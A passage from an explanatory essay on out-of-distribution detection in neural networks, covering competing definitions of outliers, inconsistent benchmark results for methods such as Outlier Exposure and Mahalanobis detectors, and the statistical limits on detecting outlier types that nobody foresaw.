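Later researchers have tried to detect novelty more directly. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) attributes consistent misses to new features that a pretrained network does not represent well, and reduces them by also scoring what the network leaves unexplained. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) found that training gives small weights to some features that could help separate known classes from unknown ones. Their detector uses the features both before and after these weights suppress them,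 and they report a significant improvement over earlier methods. If networks already compute such signals, some failures are due to the choice of score rather than a lack of the right outliers in training.

### What counts as an outlier

Part of the disagreement comes from the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD). Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the usual definition, which requires only that the data follow a different distribution. A photo collection with 60% cats meets that definition relative to one with 50% cats, even though every photo in it may be ordinary. They distinguish four types of OOD data (transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions) and warn that progress on one may look like progress on all of them.

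Li and colleagues also conclude that the definition depends on the user. ID data alone cannot determine which differences matter. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of dogs and cats, but the dogs belong to 1,000 breeds and the cats to ten. A model of how common each breed is would rate any dog as 100 times more unusual than any cat, which is useless to someone who wants to detect other animals.

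An auxiliary set therefore has two functions that are easy to confuse. It gives the network examples of what the user regards as an outlier, and it represents kinds of outlier that it doesn't contain. It can do the first well and the second badly. The film-review classifier had the reverse problem, because its training carried over to IMDB reviews that a user might want to keep.

Results also vary with the choice of data when the definition stays the same. Tajwar and colleagues compared MSP, ODIN, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance and a new method of their own on 16 pairs of ID data and outliers, and none was best on every pair. The Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on 12 pairs with the full training sets, but on only three with a tenth of the ID data. When they tuned both methods' settings on outliers, the Mahalanobis detector won on 11 pairs with the full sets, but on only six with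 the smaller ones.

Tajwar and colleagues did not test OE, and Zhang and colleagues point out that their study used only three small ID datasets and a few post-hoc methods. But Zhang and colleagues' larger benchmark had no consistent winner either, since OE led on near-OOD data and lost to other methods on far-OOD data. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that researchers study narrower problems, where one method might do consistently better. For OE, this would mean a claim about, say, unfamiliar skin conditions in photographs from one group of clinics, rather than about outliers in general.

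Guerin et al. (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, go further and argue that a safety monitor should be judged on how well it discards wrong predictions. They report that good results on OOD data can give a false impression of safety. An advantage of their criterion is that developers can measure errors on ID data directly. Unknown classes remain a problem because every prediction on an input with no correct label is wrong, and developers still need examples of such inputs to test whether the monitor discards them.

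### Kinds of outlier that nobody foresaw

Test outliers kept separate from the auxiliary outliers are new to the network, but a researcher still had to think of them, or at least find them in someone else's collection. They are therefore not unknown unknowns, and success on them is evidence about foreseen types of outlier.

The size of the resulting uncertainty depends on how common unforeseen types are. If a share a of the outliers in use belongs to foreseen types, then

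share missed = a × (share missed among foreseen types) + (1 − a) × (share missed among unforeseen types)

If 80% of outliers belong to foreseen types and the detector misses 5% of those, it misses between 4% and 24% of all outliers, depending on how many of the unforeseen ones it detects. A benchmark made only of foreseen types cannot narrow that range without a further assumption.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without an assumption about which outliers are relevant. Informally, the outliers might look like whatever inputs a detector scores as most normal. OE makes its assumption through the auxiliary data, so it is easy to overlook.

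Supporters of OE can reply that all inference from samples has this limit. Doctors, for example, prescribe drugs to patients who were not in the trials. The reply is correct, and it answers the demand for proof that a detector will catch everything. But an ordinary accuracy test uses a random sample of ID images, so researchers can use statistical theory to estimate how far the result is likely to be from the true figure. They cannot do the same for future outliers, because they cannot draw a random sample of the types that will turn up.

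Even a random sample of outlier types would have to be much larger than usual. Suppose researchers could draw eight types at random, as many as the outlier sets on which Hendrycks and colleagues tested each CIFAR classifier, and the detector worked on all eight. With 95% confidence, they could conclude only that it fails on no more than 31% of types. They would need 59 types without a failure to bring that limit below 5%.

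The selection matters less if how hard a type is to foresee has no connection to how hard it is to detect. Dietterich and Guyer mention electric unicycles and roller skis as new kinds of vehicle that a road system might encounter. Few people would have put an electric unicycle in a test set before it was invented, but it may be no harder to detect than other unusual vehicles. Benchmarks could even be harder than real use, because researchers often choose test outliers that are difficult for existing detectors.

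There is at least one reason, however, to expect the outlier types missing from benchmarks to be harder to detect. People assemble test sets from outliers that somebody has recognised as such. If a new skin disease looks like eczema, doctors may record it as eczema, and it will not appear in any collection of rare conditions. It may even be in the ID data under the wrong label. The missing types will then include a disproportionate number that resemble ID data, and those are the hardest to detect.

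Researchers could partly test for this by training a detector only on data and auxiliary outliers from before a certain date, then testing it on kinds of object or disease that people first described later. Nobody could have selected those types when the training data were collected. The test would still leave out new types that everyone continues to mistake for familiar ones.
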